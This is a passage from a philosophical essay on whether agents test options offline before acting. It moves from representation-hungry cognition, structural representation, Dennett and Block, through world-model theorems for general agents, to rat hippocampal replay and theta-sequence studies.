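Clark had already made a different reply to the critics in a 1994 paper with Josefa Toribio. They accepted that systems such as Beer's early robots worked without representations, but pointed out that these systems always had a usable signal from the environment. The agent's sensors can likewise detect the falling circles. Clark and Toribio called a problem "representation-hungry" if it concerns something absent, or something with no single recognisable signal. Their example was a macaque that avoids fights with monkeys it has seen grooming a high-ranking female, who might come to their aid. It keeps avoiding these fights long after the grooming has ended, so it seems to need some internal record of who groomed whom. Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, stresses that Clark and Toribio thought nobody had yet given a non-representational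 explanation, not that one was impossible.

Degenaar and Myin answer in *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014) that thinking about absent things requires representations only if more basic forms of cognition do. The macaque example shows why this is a serious reply. Seeing the grooming changed the monkey, and the change now affects which fights it picks. But practice also changes a tennis player, and if her improved stroke needs no inner description of past practice, the monkey's caution may need no inner description of past grooming. Anyone who says the monkey's brain must contain a record assumes that a lasting change with useful effects is a representation, which the critics deny.

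Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, try to supply the positive account that Clark and Toribio found missing. They belong to the enactive tradition, which aims to explain all cognition without inner states that carry content. Their proposal draws on affordances, the possibilities for action that an environment offers to a creature with the right skills. They argue that people imagine and remember by using the same skills they use to deal with what is in front of them. In the example of the glass on the table, their approach suggests that a practised reacher can simply see that a longer reach would hit the glass, without simulating that reach.

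Facchin disputes the assumption that when something is absent, information about it is usually absent too. He imagines Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral, about 60 km away. She cannot see it or remember the way, but she can get directions from signs, metro maps and passers-by. When a task requires picking one signal out of many, the body can sometimes do it. Barbara Webb built a robot modelled on the female cricket, which finds males by their song. The shape of the cricket's body lets only the right sounds through, so nothing inside has to sort them.

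These arguments show that behaviour directed at something absent is weak evidence of an inner model, but they are less persuasive about untried actions. Benedetta can use a metro map to find out where a train goes because other people have already worked it out, but the surroundings often contain no record of what a new action would do. Facchin says he is not trying to prove that the brain has no representations. He admits that dreaming seems very hard to explain without them, but sets dreams aside as exceptional. However, the cases that matter most for offline hypothesis testing are those in which someone works out a result without help from the environment.

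### Maps and detectors

Defenders of representation still have to explain what distinguishes a stand-in from any other useful link in a causal chain. Many appeal to structural representation, in which relations between the parts of an inner state mirror relations between the parts of the thing it represents, as on a map. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, uses the example of a driverless car on an S-shaped track. The car contains an S-shaped groove, and a rudder that moves along the groove turns the steering wheel. The car has no sensors pointed at the track, so it gets through only if the shape of the groove matches the shape of the track.

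Resemblance and usefulness are not enough to make something a representation, since a key has to match its lock but does not represent it. Gładziejewski therefore adds that the state must be able to guide action without a causal connection to what it represents. The car's groove meets this condition in a weak sense, because nothing connects the groove to the track, although the car is on the track when it uses the groove. A stronger version of the car tests its options offline, using a miniature of itself to try out different grooves on miniature tracks before setting off. The ordinary car does not do this, even though it also has an inner map.

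His last condition is that the system can detect its own errors. A crash shows that the groove was wrong, so the car does not need to compare the groove with the track from outside. The emulator has a more precise signal, the difference between the sensed and the expected position. That signal disappears when the emulator runs offline, so an animal has to actually reach to discover a mistake in the reach it imagined.

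Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2017 that such maps differ from detectors like the cockroach's hairs in which kind of error explains a failure. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga takes up a test that they and Shea suggested, which is to change how well the inner relations match the outer ones and see whether success changes too. If someone bends the groove, the car will leave the track at the corresponding corner. Artiga contrasts this with a nocturnal cricket that has a cell that fires when the cricket hears a bat. Suppose the cell fires 50 times as fast when a bat is near as when none is. If a drug changed this to 100 times but the cell still switched on and off at the right moments, the cricket would escape just as often, because it uses the cell's two states but not the relation between them.

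Artiga nevertheless doubts that structure is what makes a state a clear case of representation. He considers five definitions, each stricter than the last.

| What the definition requires | A mechanism that meets it |
|---|---|
| A structural match helps explain why the system succeeds | The cricket's bat-detecting cell |
| The system also uses the relations between its inner states | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
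| Some part of the system responds to those relations | Neurons that fire together when two features belong to one object |
| The system performs different mathematical operations on its states | An insect that compares a remembered view with the current one to find food |
| The system can also use the states offline | A rat's internal map of places |

The loose definitions include detectors or simple associations, which defenders of structural representation want to exclude. The strict definitions exclude them by adding requirements, but Artiga suspects that these requirements, rather than the structural match, then explain why something counts as a representation. A rat's map seems a clear case of representation because the rat can use it to deal with places other than its current location. Since the cricket's cell also depends on a structural match, the match cannot explain why the map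 is a better example. He also doubts that the added features naturally occur together, and if they do not, the strict definitions may not pick out a real kind of mechanism.

His criticism weakens the claim that finding a map-like state in an animal or a machine settles whether it thinks. Structure may still be useful, since accurate offline predictions may depend on a good map.

Offline activity does not settle the question either, as Artiga's example of the body clock shows. The clock normally responds to daylight but can keep time for days in the dark, like a detector that goes on running without its stimulus. It may signal that dawn is near, but the signal is the same whatever the animal is about to do. An emulator's predictions change with the command it receives, so an animal can use them to compare one action with another.

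## Judging by behaviour: what successful action shows about an agent's inside

An observer who watches someone reach around a glass cannot see whether an emulator ran first. Some philosophers think this hardly matters because, in their view, an agent that reliably acts as if it weighs its options does weigh them, whatever its insides are like. People apply this standard every day when they say, without examining a neighbour's brain, that she considered two routes to work and took the shorter one.

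### The intentional stance

Dennett gave this position its best-known form in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), which distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its designer intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict that it will take an undefended queen, even though they cannot follow its circuits.

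For Dennett, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail is a believer, and nobody has to find a belief inside it first. When the stance works on something, researchers have a reason to look inside it for states they can interpret as representations.

Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* (1991) that beliefs can be real patterns rather than convenient fictions. He counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. He illustrates this with 900-dot pictures of black and white bars in which some dots are wrong at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, describing the picture takes only the rule for the bars plus about 90 bits for the 9 exceptions, at about 10 bits each. If half the dots are wrong, the exceptions alone take about 4,500 bits, so the rule saves nothing. The pattern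 in the picture with 1% of its dots wrong is imperfect but real, and it would be there even if nobody noticed it.

Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in behaviour. His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of these cells. An observer could predict its behaviour by calculating every cell at every step, or by working out the best chess move. The second method sometimes fails, but it takes far less calculation. If treating the system as weighing its moves predicts it this well, Dennett thinks the observer doesn't need to establish any further fact about its inside.

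The argument is persuasive for beliefs and desires but weaker for weighing options. To predict that a good chess computer will take the queen, the observer only has to assume that it wants to win and knows the position. Also assuming that it compared several moves adds nothing to the prediction, so compactness gives no reason to include that assumption. Dennett's own distinction between Skinnerian and Popperian creatures also depends on what happens before the creature acts.

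### Belief as a set of tendencies

Curry (2023), in *Morgan’s Quaker gun and the species of belief*, describes a related dispute about what a belief is, using the example of Curry's own belief that three cats are meowing in the kitchen. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that this belief consists of tendencies to act, think and feel in ways that fit the cats being there. Eric Mandelbaum holds that it is a part of the mind or brain that produces those tendencies. Schwitzgebel's dispositional view also counts tendencies to draw a silent conclusion or to feel surprise, so it is not behaviourism.

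Curry tries to reconcile Schwitzgebel's and Mandelbaum's views by arguing that "belief" refers both to "attitudes of belief", which ordinary people attribute to one another and to their pets, and to "cognitive states of belief", which some scientists posit as working parts that explain behaviour. On this view, Schwitzgebel may be right about the attitudes and Mandelbaum about the cognitive states. Even if scientists found no such states, people would still have attitudes of belief.

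This is a sensible way to treat belief, but it does not extend to thinking ahead, because offline hypothesis testing is a process inside the agent. An agent could have every tendency that goes with believing a repair will work without having predicted the result of any other repair. Andrews and Radenovic, in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, argue that if belief is non-representational, researchers need different methods and should start by studying animals in their social and ecological settings. Such studies could show what an animal tends to do, but would reveal less about how it chose.

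Curry also discusses the ethologist C. Lloyd Morgan's 1892 rule against explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can fairly explain it. George Romanes had credited dogs with a general idea of "good for eating". Morgan replied that a dog needs only to recognise particular things as good to eat, and that he knew of no evidence that the idea could occur to a dog apart from the food that suggests it. He was asking, in effect, whether the dog's idea was stimulus-decoupled. Behaviourists later used the rule to dismiss animal thought altogether. Curry thinks it should only make researchers think twice, because someone can find a behaviourist interpretation of any observable behaviour.

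### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block attacked the behavioural position in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines a machine for typed conversations of limited length. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length in advance. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all the lines so far and types the next one. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in the replies is the programmers'. If he is right, sensible behaviour is not enough for thought.

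The table would be very large. Suppose each of the judge's remarks is ten words long, and at each point ten different words could sensibly come next. There are then 10^10, or ten billion, possible remarks. The table must hold a reply to every possible series of remarks, so it needs 10^20 entries for the second remark and 10^100 for the tenth. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a table with one entry per atom would use them all by the eighth remark. Packing a trillion entries into each atom would extend the conversation by only one remark.

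Block was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a definition fails if it misclassifies any possible case, however remote. Critics who call his machine irrelevant because no physical system could hold it therefore do not answer him. Block also observed that adding a condition to exclude such enormous searches makes intelligence depend on how the machine works inside, as he had argued.

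The reply works better as a point about evidence. A real machine that can converse sensibly about almost anything must generate its answers from something far smaller than Block's table, so it must exploit regularities in language and the world. But it need not predict the results of its actions. Simon's ant, for example, can cross any beach by following one compact rule without predicting anything.

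For narrower tasks, a lookup table can be small enough to store. Chess programmers have computed the outcome, with best play, of every position with seven or fewer pieces, hundreds of trillions in all. A program can use these tables by generating each legal move, looking up the outcome of the position it leads to, and choosing the move with the best outcome. This is a simple form of offline hypothesis testing. A second program could play the same moves without comparing anything if its table stored the best move for each position. An opponent who saw only the moves could not tell the two programs apart.

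### What the world-model theorem assumes

If a widely competent agent cannot rely on a lookup table, it may have to contain a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim by showing that an observer can recover a model of the environment from the choices of any agent that succeeds at a sufficiently varied set of goals.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can take at least two actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A compound goal joins several sequences of simple goals with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might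 have to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps, or else find an engineer. The depth of a compound goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

The agent is a policy, a mapping from its situation to its action. Here the situation includes everything that has happened so far and the current goal. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the agent satisfies a regret bound:

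P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds)

The failure rate δ measures how far the agent may fall short of the best policy. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition doesn't specify how the agent works inside.

### Recovering probabilities from choices

Suppose pressing a handle opens a door with probability 0.35, and an observer wants to learn this probability. The observer gives an agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left, press the handle 20 times, returning to the closed door each time, and succeed if the door opens at most k times. Or it can turn right, make the same 20 attempts, and succeed if the door opens more than k times. The agent's first turn therefore shows which result it treats as more likely.

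| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.5% | 75.5% | Turn right |
| 6 | 41.7% | 58.3% | Turn right |
| 7 | 60.1% | 39.9% | Turn left |
| 8 | 76.2% | 23.8% | Turn left |

As the observer raises k, an optimal agent switches from right to left when k reaches 7. The observer estimates the probability as 7/20, or 0.35, which happens to be exactly right. An agent with a δ of 0.3 might already switch at 6, since 41.7% is more than 70% of 58.3%, which would make the estimate 0.30. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the observer recovers the whole world model without looking inside the agent.

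Richens and colleagues prove that the error always satisfies:

|estimated P − true P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Twenty attempts require a goal depth of 41, because each attempt adds two steps to the initial turn. For the door and an optimal agent, the bound at that depth is about 0.107. It falls to about 0.011 at a depth of 4,001. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound reaches about 0.011 at a depth of 40,001. So even a weak agent must contain an accurate model if it maintains that fraction of the best possible rate on long enough goals.

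A companion theorem shows that this does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Even if such an agent is optimal, we can't infer any limits on the probabilities from its choices, because it needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It will press the handle rather than pull it whether the success rates are 35% for pressing and 10% for pulling, or 90% and 80%. Similarly, a cockroach could escape as well as possible from every gust of air without any internal estimate of its chances.

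Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could replace theories that explain advanced cognition by social complexity or other special pressures, since even simple navigation goals require a world model. This would undercut Sterelny's evolutionary account. But the theorem concerns what an agent must contain if it succeeds at such goals. It doesn't address why evolution would favour animals that succeed at them, which is what Sterelny was trying to explain.

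Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At a maximum depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' training experience grew from 500 steps to 10,000. The agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the method still worked well on average. However, each agent had learned an explicit world model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one. It does not show that an agent built without a model acquires one.

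### Extensions and limits

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption, but its estimate is less accurate. In the door example with a δ of 0.2, an agent that always makes a definite choice must switch at exactly 7. An agent that may toss a coin can do so at 6 and at 7, because winning half the time is more than 80% of the best possible rate. The observer can then tell only that the switch is somewhere from 6 to 8. If δ reaches 0.5, the agent can toss a coin every time and reveal nothing.

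Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that cannot fully observe their state. In the proof, the test goals require an agent to get only its opening bet right. After that first action, it can wander at random and still do as well as possible, because it will eventually come back to the door and there is no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes notes that adding a time penalty might make the result false. An agent may also achieve one of these goals without knowing it, since the goals refer to states it cannot see. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent might not need the true probabilities.

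Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes that an agent performs well on average instead of assuming that it succeeds at every goal. Nayebi also shows that an agent that cannot see everything needs memory. Suppose an agent has the same view after two different histories, but a door will open 90% of the time after one and 10% of the time after the other. If the histories are equally common, an agent that cannot tell them apart wins only half its bets on whether the door will open, while one that remembers can win 90%. Success then requires a state that outlasts the events that produced it. Like the cat's belief about the mouse in the hole, this state need not be stimulus-decoupled.

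Nayebi distinguishes between showing that an agent must make certain predictions and recovering the exact probabilities. An agent that bets correctly on whether the door will open makes the same bet whether the chance is 60% or 90%, so an observer has to vary the odds to find the probability. Even then, if pressing and pulling each open the door half the time, the observer cannot tell from those probabilities whether pulling would have worked on an occasion when pressing failed. This limit matters little for testing options in advance, which requires only a prediction for each action.

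A more serious limit concerns the regret bound itself. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent chooses deterministically from the current state and goal alone, and is less than optimal, it will break any useful bound on some sufficiently deep goal. Testing such an agent on deeper goals therefore cannot make the recovered model arbitrarily accurate. Lu and colleagues instead certify individual transitions on which the agent performs well. For goals of depth 100, they bound the error at 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the original theorem. But certifying a transition requires its true probability or a good estimate of it, so the method checks an agent's knowledge against facts the tester already has.

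In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door, but often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. They also prove that where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the world that makes its behaviour look competent. For example, a robot that keeps driving into a dead end looks sensible if we suppose it expects a passage there. This is a problem for the intentional stance, which interprets agents as rational, because an observer may attribute a false belief to the robot when it has only a bad habit. Poor performance also does not show that an agent lacks a model, since it may have a good model and plan badly with it.

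### Containing a model without running it

Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model exists in the agent's policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". A small version of Block's table illustrates the difference. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome (20 × 5 × 20). With 20 values of k for each, an agent starting from a given state needs 40,000 stored first actions, plus 400 entries to find its way back to any state from any other. An agent using this table would do as well as possible on all the compound goals in the proof, and an observer could recover the world model from it. Yet on any given task the agent would only look up a first action and then follow stored directions.

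A defender of the behavioural position can answer that a general agent faces far more goals than these. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no table could cover them all. An agent that handled most of them would have to work out its actions from something compact, and planning with a world model is an obvious way to do that. This is a good reason to suspect that a very general agent plans, but the theorem does not prove it, because the proof uses only a small set of goals that a table can handle.

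No proof that starts from the policy alone could close the gap. Suppose one agent plans with a model and another has the same policy because it stores a copy of all the first agent's choices. Any conclusion that follows from the policy applies to both. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that theorems of this kind treat the agent as a mapping from a known task to a policy, and that the world model is found by querying that mapping. The observer makes the queries and combines the answers, neither of which the agent needs to do.

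*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much information about the world an optimal policy for a single reward contains, and explicitly makes no claim about the form an inner model takes. The amount is n log m bits, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, just enough to specify one action for each state. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by contrast, cites a theorem by Richens and colleagues as showing that general-purpose agents need world models. This is accurate if "world model" means information that an observer could recover, but a reader could easily take it to mean a simulator that the agent consults.

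Behaviour can reveal more if researchers look at how an agent learns as well as how well it performs. Suppose the door starts to stick, and the agent discovers this while pursuing one goal. If all its choices about the door depend on a single stored estimate, they should shift at once, whereas each entry in the table would need separate correction. A similar test would be whether a monkey that learned about a thicket through encounters with distant eagles would use the thicket to escape a close one. A positive result would be good evidence that the agent's information about the door is response-decoupled, but it would not show that the agent predicts what will happen each time it reaches for the handle. The agent might work out all its new choices soon after discovering the fault, while doing nothing visible, and look them up from then on.

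## When offline activity counts as testing an option: the evidence from rats

Behaviour alone cannot settle whether an animal thinks ahead, but researchers can record from a rat's brain while it chooses. In the hippocampus, a region that supports memory and navigation, they have found activity that corresponds to places where the rat is not. Some of them describe this activity as planning or imagination. But a memory, a dream or a random burst of activity can also concern a distant place without anything present prompting it, and none of these has to test anything. *The recursive grammar of mental time travel* (2024) gives the human example of someone reading a dull passage who suddenly notices that their mind has drifted off, though their eyes are still moving across the page.

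### From a decoupled state to a test

Suppose a rat stands at the fork of a maze, and the activity that normally accompanies running down the left arm starts up in its brain. This counts as testing the option of going left only if several other conditions are met.

To count as testing an option, offline activity has to concern something the rat could do next. This condition comes from the definition of planning that Gärdenfors took from Gulz. The rat may have run down the left arm many times before, as long as it has not yet done so on this occasion. Those earlier runs make the condition hard to check, because remembering the last run and thinking of the next one may involve the same cells.

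The rat also has to predict what would follow. In Craik's account of reasoning, this is the step where the thinker derives new symbols from old ones. A rat that represents the left arm, but not the food or the empty dish at the end of it, has brought an option to mind without testing it. Under Godfrey-Smith's stricter standard for Popperian creatures, something inside the animal must also assess the predicted consequences.

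It then has to compare options, as in the example of the two imagined reaches for a glass. The options need not both be actions, since an animal could predict that a jump would end in a fall and stay where it is.

Offline activity counts as testing an option only if the result affects what the animal does, as when Dennett's Popperian creature rejects a bad option. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) argue in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice* that if activity before a choice is planning, its content should be related to the choice that follows, either by drawing the animal to a place or by steering it away. A correlation would still not show that the activity influenced the choice, because a rat that has already decided to go left may represent the left arm as a result.

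### Keeping a supposition apart from belief

Finally, as Camp and Shupe pointed out, the animal must not mistake the supposition for a fact. A rat that did so might try to eat at the fork. Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, analysed this problem in small children, who begin to pretend at about 18 to 24 months. A child who talks into a banana is still learning what telephones are. If she simply linked her idea of a telephone to the banana, the idea would come to cover bananas too. Each pretence would make her ideas less useful, and soon she could no longer pretend that a banana was a telephone, because she would take it to be one. Leslie calls this "representational abuse".

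In Leslie's solution, the child's mind copies the thought "this is a banana" and puts the copy in something like quotation marks. Inside the marks she can change it to "this banana is a telephone", while the original still guides what she does with bananas. Leslie calls this decoupling, because the copy loses its normal connections to input and output, and also says that pretend contents must be "quarantined". Quarantine is the clearer word, since a pretence need not be stimulus-decoupled; the banana in the child's hand may have prompted the game. Dreams are the reverse case, because nothing in the bedroom prompts them but the dreamer usually takes them for real.

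Ordinary knowledge still applies to quarantined representations. A child who pretends that an empty cup contains tea can turn it over and conclude that the table is wet, using the same rule that applies to real tea. Leslie's principle is that a conclusion drawn from a pretend premise is also pretend, so the child doesn't expect the table to be actually wet.

Offline activity that tests an option must be slightly less isolated from belief and action than a game is. The rat should not conclude that it has reached the food, but it must be able to conclude that going left would take it to the food, and to act on that.

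Leslie thinks quarantine depends on metarepresentation, the ability to represent a representation, which he treats as the beginning of a child's understanding of minds. If quarantine always required this ability, few people would expect to find it in rats. But an animal might also keep suppositions separate from beliefs by using different cells for the two, or the same cells at different times.

### Reading a place from a rat's brain

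Many cells in the hippocampus fire mainly when the rat is in one particular part of its surroundings. By recording many of these place cells at once, researchers can estimate which place the activity corresponds to, which they call decoding. Johnson (2008), in *On the use of cognitive maps*, sets out the standard method, which uses Bayes' rule:

P(place | firing) = P(firing | place) × P(place) / P(firing)

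Suppose cell A usually fires in the left arm of a maze and cell B in the right arm, and at one moment A fires and B does not. Suppose also that all places are equally likely beforehand and that each cell fires independently of the other at any given place. The calculation is then as follows.

| Place | Chance that A fires | Chance that B is silent | Product | Probability of the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
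| Left arm | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.380 | 83% |
| Stem | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 10% |
| Right arm | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 7% |

If the decoder indicates the left arm while the rat is on the stem, either the decoder is wrong or the hippocampus is representing somewhere else. Johnson distinguishes these cases by checking whether the active cells represent the same place. If most of the cells for the left arm fire together while the others stay quiet, the pattern is a coherent representation of the left arm. If cells for scattered places fire at once, decoder error is the better explanation.

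Johnson and David Redish published the best-known experiments of this kind in 2007. In one, six rats ran 21 sessions on a maze with four T-shaped junctions in a row. Only one side of the track had food in any session, and over the first laps the rats quickly became more likely to complete a lap without an error. In the other, two rats ran 15 sessions on a maze with a single junction, where a tone on the stem told them which arm would have food. At the choice points, the decoded place could move ahead of the rat to places it might go next. These sweeps tended to occur when the rat paused and looked one way and then the other, which psychologists call vicarious trial and error. The sweeps also depended on the task and on the rat's experience of it.

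The sweeps meet the condition that the activity be about an open option. They are much weaker evidence of prediction, because the decoder identifies places and not what the rat expects to find there. They also do not show whether the sweep affected the turn.

Activity that represents a threatening place comes closer to representing a predicted outcome. *Dorsal hippocampus represents locations to avoid as well as locations to approach during approach-avoidance conflict* (2025) describes rats that left their nest, approached a robot that might attack them, and sometimes turned back partway. Just before they turned, the place decoded from their hippocampal activity was concentrated at the point where the attack might come. That point was still represented after the rat had begun to flee and was no longer considering whether to go on, so this isn't clear evidence that the rat foresaw the attack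 and changed its mind. The researchers suggest more cautiously that the activity represents places the animal is concerned about.

### Alternating between two paths

A rat fleeing an owl cannot stop at every fork to look both ways. In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) asked whether the hippocampus can represent options fast enough for a moving animal. They recorded 1,756 cells from twelve rats in a maze with a central stem that split into a left and a right arm. The rats had to alternate between the arms without a cue, and ran at up to about 50 cm a second.

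As a rat approached the fork, its hippocampal activity could alternate between representing one arm and the other about eight times a second. It switched with each cycle of the theta rhythm, a regular oscillation in the hippocampus of a moving rat. One cycle lasts about 125 milliseconds, in which a rat at full speed covers some 6 cm. Kay and colleagues found 141 stretches in which the decoded arm switched on at least four successive cycles, and 93 of them were individually unlikely to be chance. When they shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times, they rarely got as much regular alternation as in the real data (p = 0.0034). The alternation often occurred while rats were running fast and not looking from side to side.

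Comparing two options would require representing both in quick succession. *Thinking about possibilities* (2022) concludes from such findings that even fairly simple mammalian brains can support basic representations of two alternatives. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* (2022) suggests that the hippocampus represents possibilities in general, not just events that the animal remembers or expects. But neither claim implies that the animal compares the options, and Kay and colleagues decoded nothing that corresponds to the result of a comparison. The activity did not reliably predict which arm the rat would take. The rat might still compare the arms, since a fair comparison could represent both equally and leave the decision to another part of the brain, but the experiment gives no evidence that the activity affects the choice.

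Slower changes in activity do predict the rat's coming choice. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2021) reports that the pattern of firing over a whole run predicts it well above chance, even on the stem that both routes share. That pattern could be a plan or the trace of a decision already made.

The experiment by Kay and colleagues is more relevant to quarantine. Within each theta cycle, the rat's current position tended to be represented in the first half and the alternatives in the second. Loren Frank, the senior researcher, said in a Howard Hughes Medical Institute news release that confusing what is real with what is possible is "called a delusion", though he described any link to mental illness as highly speculative. Timing could keep supposition and fact apart without any metarepresentation, provided that the rest of the brain responds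 differently to the two halves of the cycle. The rat's behaviour doesn't show whether it does. A rat on the stem doesn't behave as if it had arrived in the left arm, but that would also be true if the rest of its brain ignored the alternatives altogether.

The alternation itself can now be explained without assuming that the rat is comparing options. The hippocampus receives much of its input from the medial entorhinal cortex, where Vollan and colleagues found in 2025 that activity points alternately to the left and right of the rat's path, in open spaces as well as in mazes, and even in sleep. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, simulated a rat whose entorhinal activity swept forward at 20 degrees to one side and then the other, regardless of walls. A decoder can assign activity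 only to places the animal has visited, so when a sweep went off the track to the left, the decoder assigned it to the nearest such place, the left arm. The simulated rat seemed to be considering both arms, although the model had no goals and no mechanism for choosing.

Nakano and colleagues then analysed recordings of 287 cells in the hippocampus of a real rat and 681 in and next to its entorhinal cortex. The entorhinal cells led the matching hippocampal cells by about 35 milliseconds. The alternation also appeared on the way back, when the rule always required the same turn, and at a corner where the rat could go only one way.

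The result comes from only one rat and needs repeating, but it badly weakens the argument from alternation to deliberation, because a rat has nothing to decide at a corner with one exit. An automatic scan could still be useful when the rat does have a choice. To show that a rat uses the scan, researchers would need to find something that responds to what the scan turns up.

### Replay before a choice

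During replay, which sometimes happens when a rat pauses or sleeps, the rat's place cells fire in bursts that run through a path far faster than the rat could travel it. Replay is more fully offline than Kay's alternation, because the rat is not moving along the path and its surroundings do not supply the sequence. In studies cited by Gillespie and colleagues, replay also covered ground the rats had never crossed, such as shortcuts they had not used and places they could see but not enter. *Wandering tales* (2013) suggests that the rat might be imagining these journeys.

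Gillespie and colleagues tested this planning hypothesis against a rival, that replay helps to store and maintain memories. They trained four rats on a maze with eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward at any time. On each trial a rat went to a home port, then to one of two central ports, where it had to keep its nose in place for 2 to 20 seconds. All eight arms then lit up and it could visit one. After the rat found the rewarding arm, that arm gave between 4 and 15 rewards before the reward moved to another arm without warning. The waits gave the rats plenty of time to plan, and between 35% and 47% of the replay events, depending on the rat, represented a part of the maze other than the one it was in.

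| If replay guides the choice | What Gillespie and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Before choosing, rats replay the arm they are about to visit | A small increase while searching, in only two of the four rats |
| Mistakes follow too little replay of the rewarding arm | No difference in three rats, and more replay before mistakes in the fourth |
| Replay of the old rewarding arm draws the rat there or keeps it away | No effect on visits to that arm |
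| Replay distinguishes correct trials from mistaken ones | A statistical model given the replay counts did little better than guessing |

The rats did replay the arm that had previously been rewarded. It made up about 20% of their replay of other arms while they were searching, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Its replay stayed above the normal rate through at least two more changes of the reward, although the rats returned to visiting it at their normal rate within a few trials. They also replayed arms they had not visited lately more than those they had just left. Both results are consistent with a system that refreshes memories that are valuable or at risk of fading.

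When a rat at the central port replays an arm it last visited six trials ago, nothing at the port indicates that arm, so the replay is close to stimulus-decoupled. The rat could also choose that arm on its next move. But the replay seems to make no difference to where the rat goes, so replay can meet two of the conditions without testing an option.

Gillespie and colleagues also suggest why replay favoured the path ahead in earlier studies. In those experiments, the rats were usually heading for a familiar, reliable reward. In the eight-arm maze, replay of the current rewarding arm became consistently more frequent only after the rat had collected about five rewards there, although it had been choosing that arm all along. The rats in the earlier studies may therefore have replayed their destination because they had often been rewarded there, rather than because they were heading there.

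The experiment is less decisive against planning in general, because the task required little of it. A rat could do well by returning to an arm that had just given a reward and trying another if it hadn't, so well-trained rats may have had no reason to plan. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supports this reservation, though its subjects were people. Before a choice, they replayed possible future paths more when planning was more beneficial. After learning the outcome, they replayed paths they had visited less recently, much like Gillespie's rats. Replay may therefore support both planning and memory preservation, and a rat that needed to plan might use it differently.

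### Rats that bring a place to mind

A rat can hardly use activity about distant places to examine one option and then another if it can't control that activity. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) tested whether rats have this control. A rat ran on a ball to move through a virtual arena towards a tall marker, where it received a drink. After about 40 minutes and 120 trips, the researchers trained a decoder to estimate the rat's position from its place cells. They then disconnected the ball, so that only the rat's brain activity could change what it saw.

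In a task the researchers called Jumper, the display moved the rat to whatever place the decoder read from its hippocampus. Three rats learned to reach the marker this way, and a fourth failed. A trip took 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.9 seconds when running, and decoding accounted for a few seconds of the difference. To check that the decoded paths were directed at the markers, the researchers kept the paths but moved the markers to random places, which would have taken far longer to reach. The rats often still ran on the ball, but in 10 of 161 trials they reached the marker while keeping still.

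In the other task, Jedi, the rat stayed at the centre of the arena and its brain activity moved an object, which had to touch the marker and stay there. The researchers found 38 periods of at least eight seconds in which the rat did not move the ball. In 34 of them it was steering the object to the marker or holding it there, and the longest lasted 44 seconds. The results hardly changed when the researchers removed all replay bursts from the data, so those bursts were not responsible.

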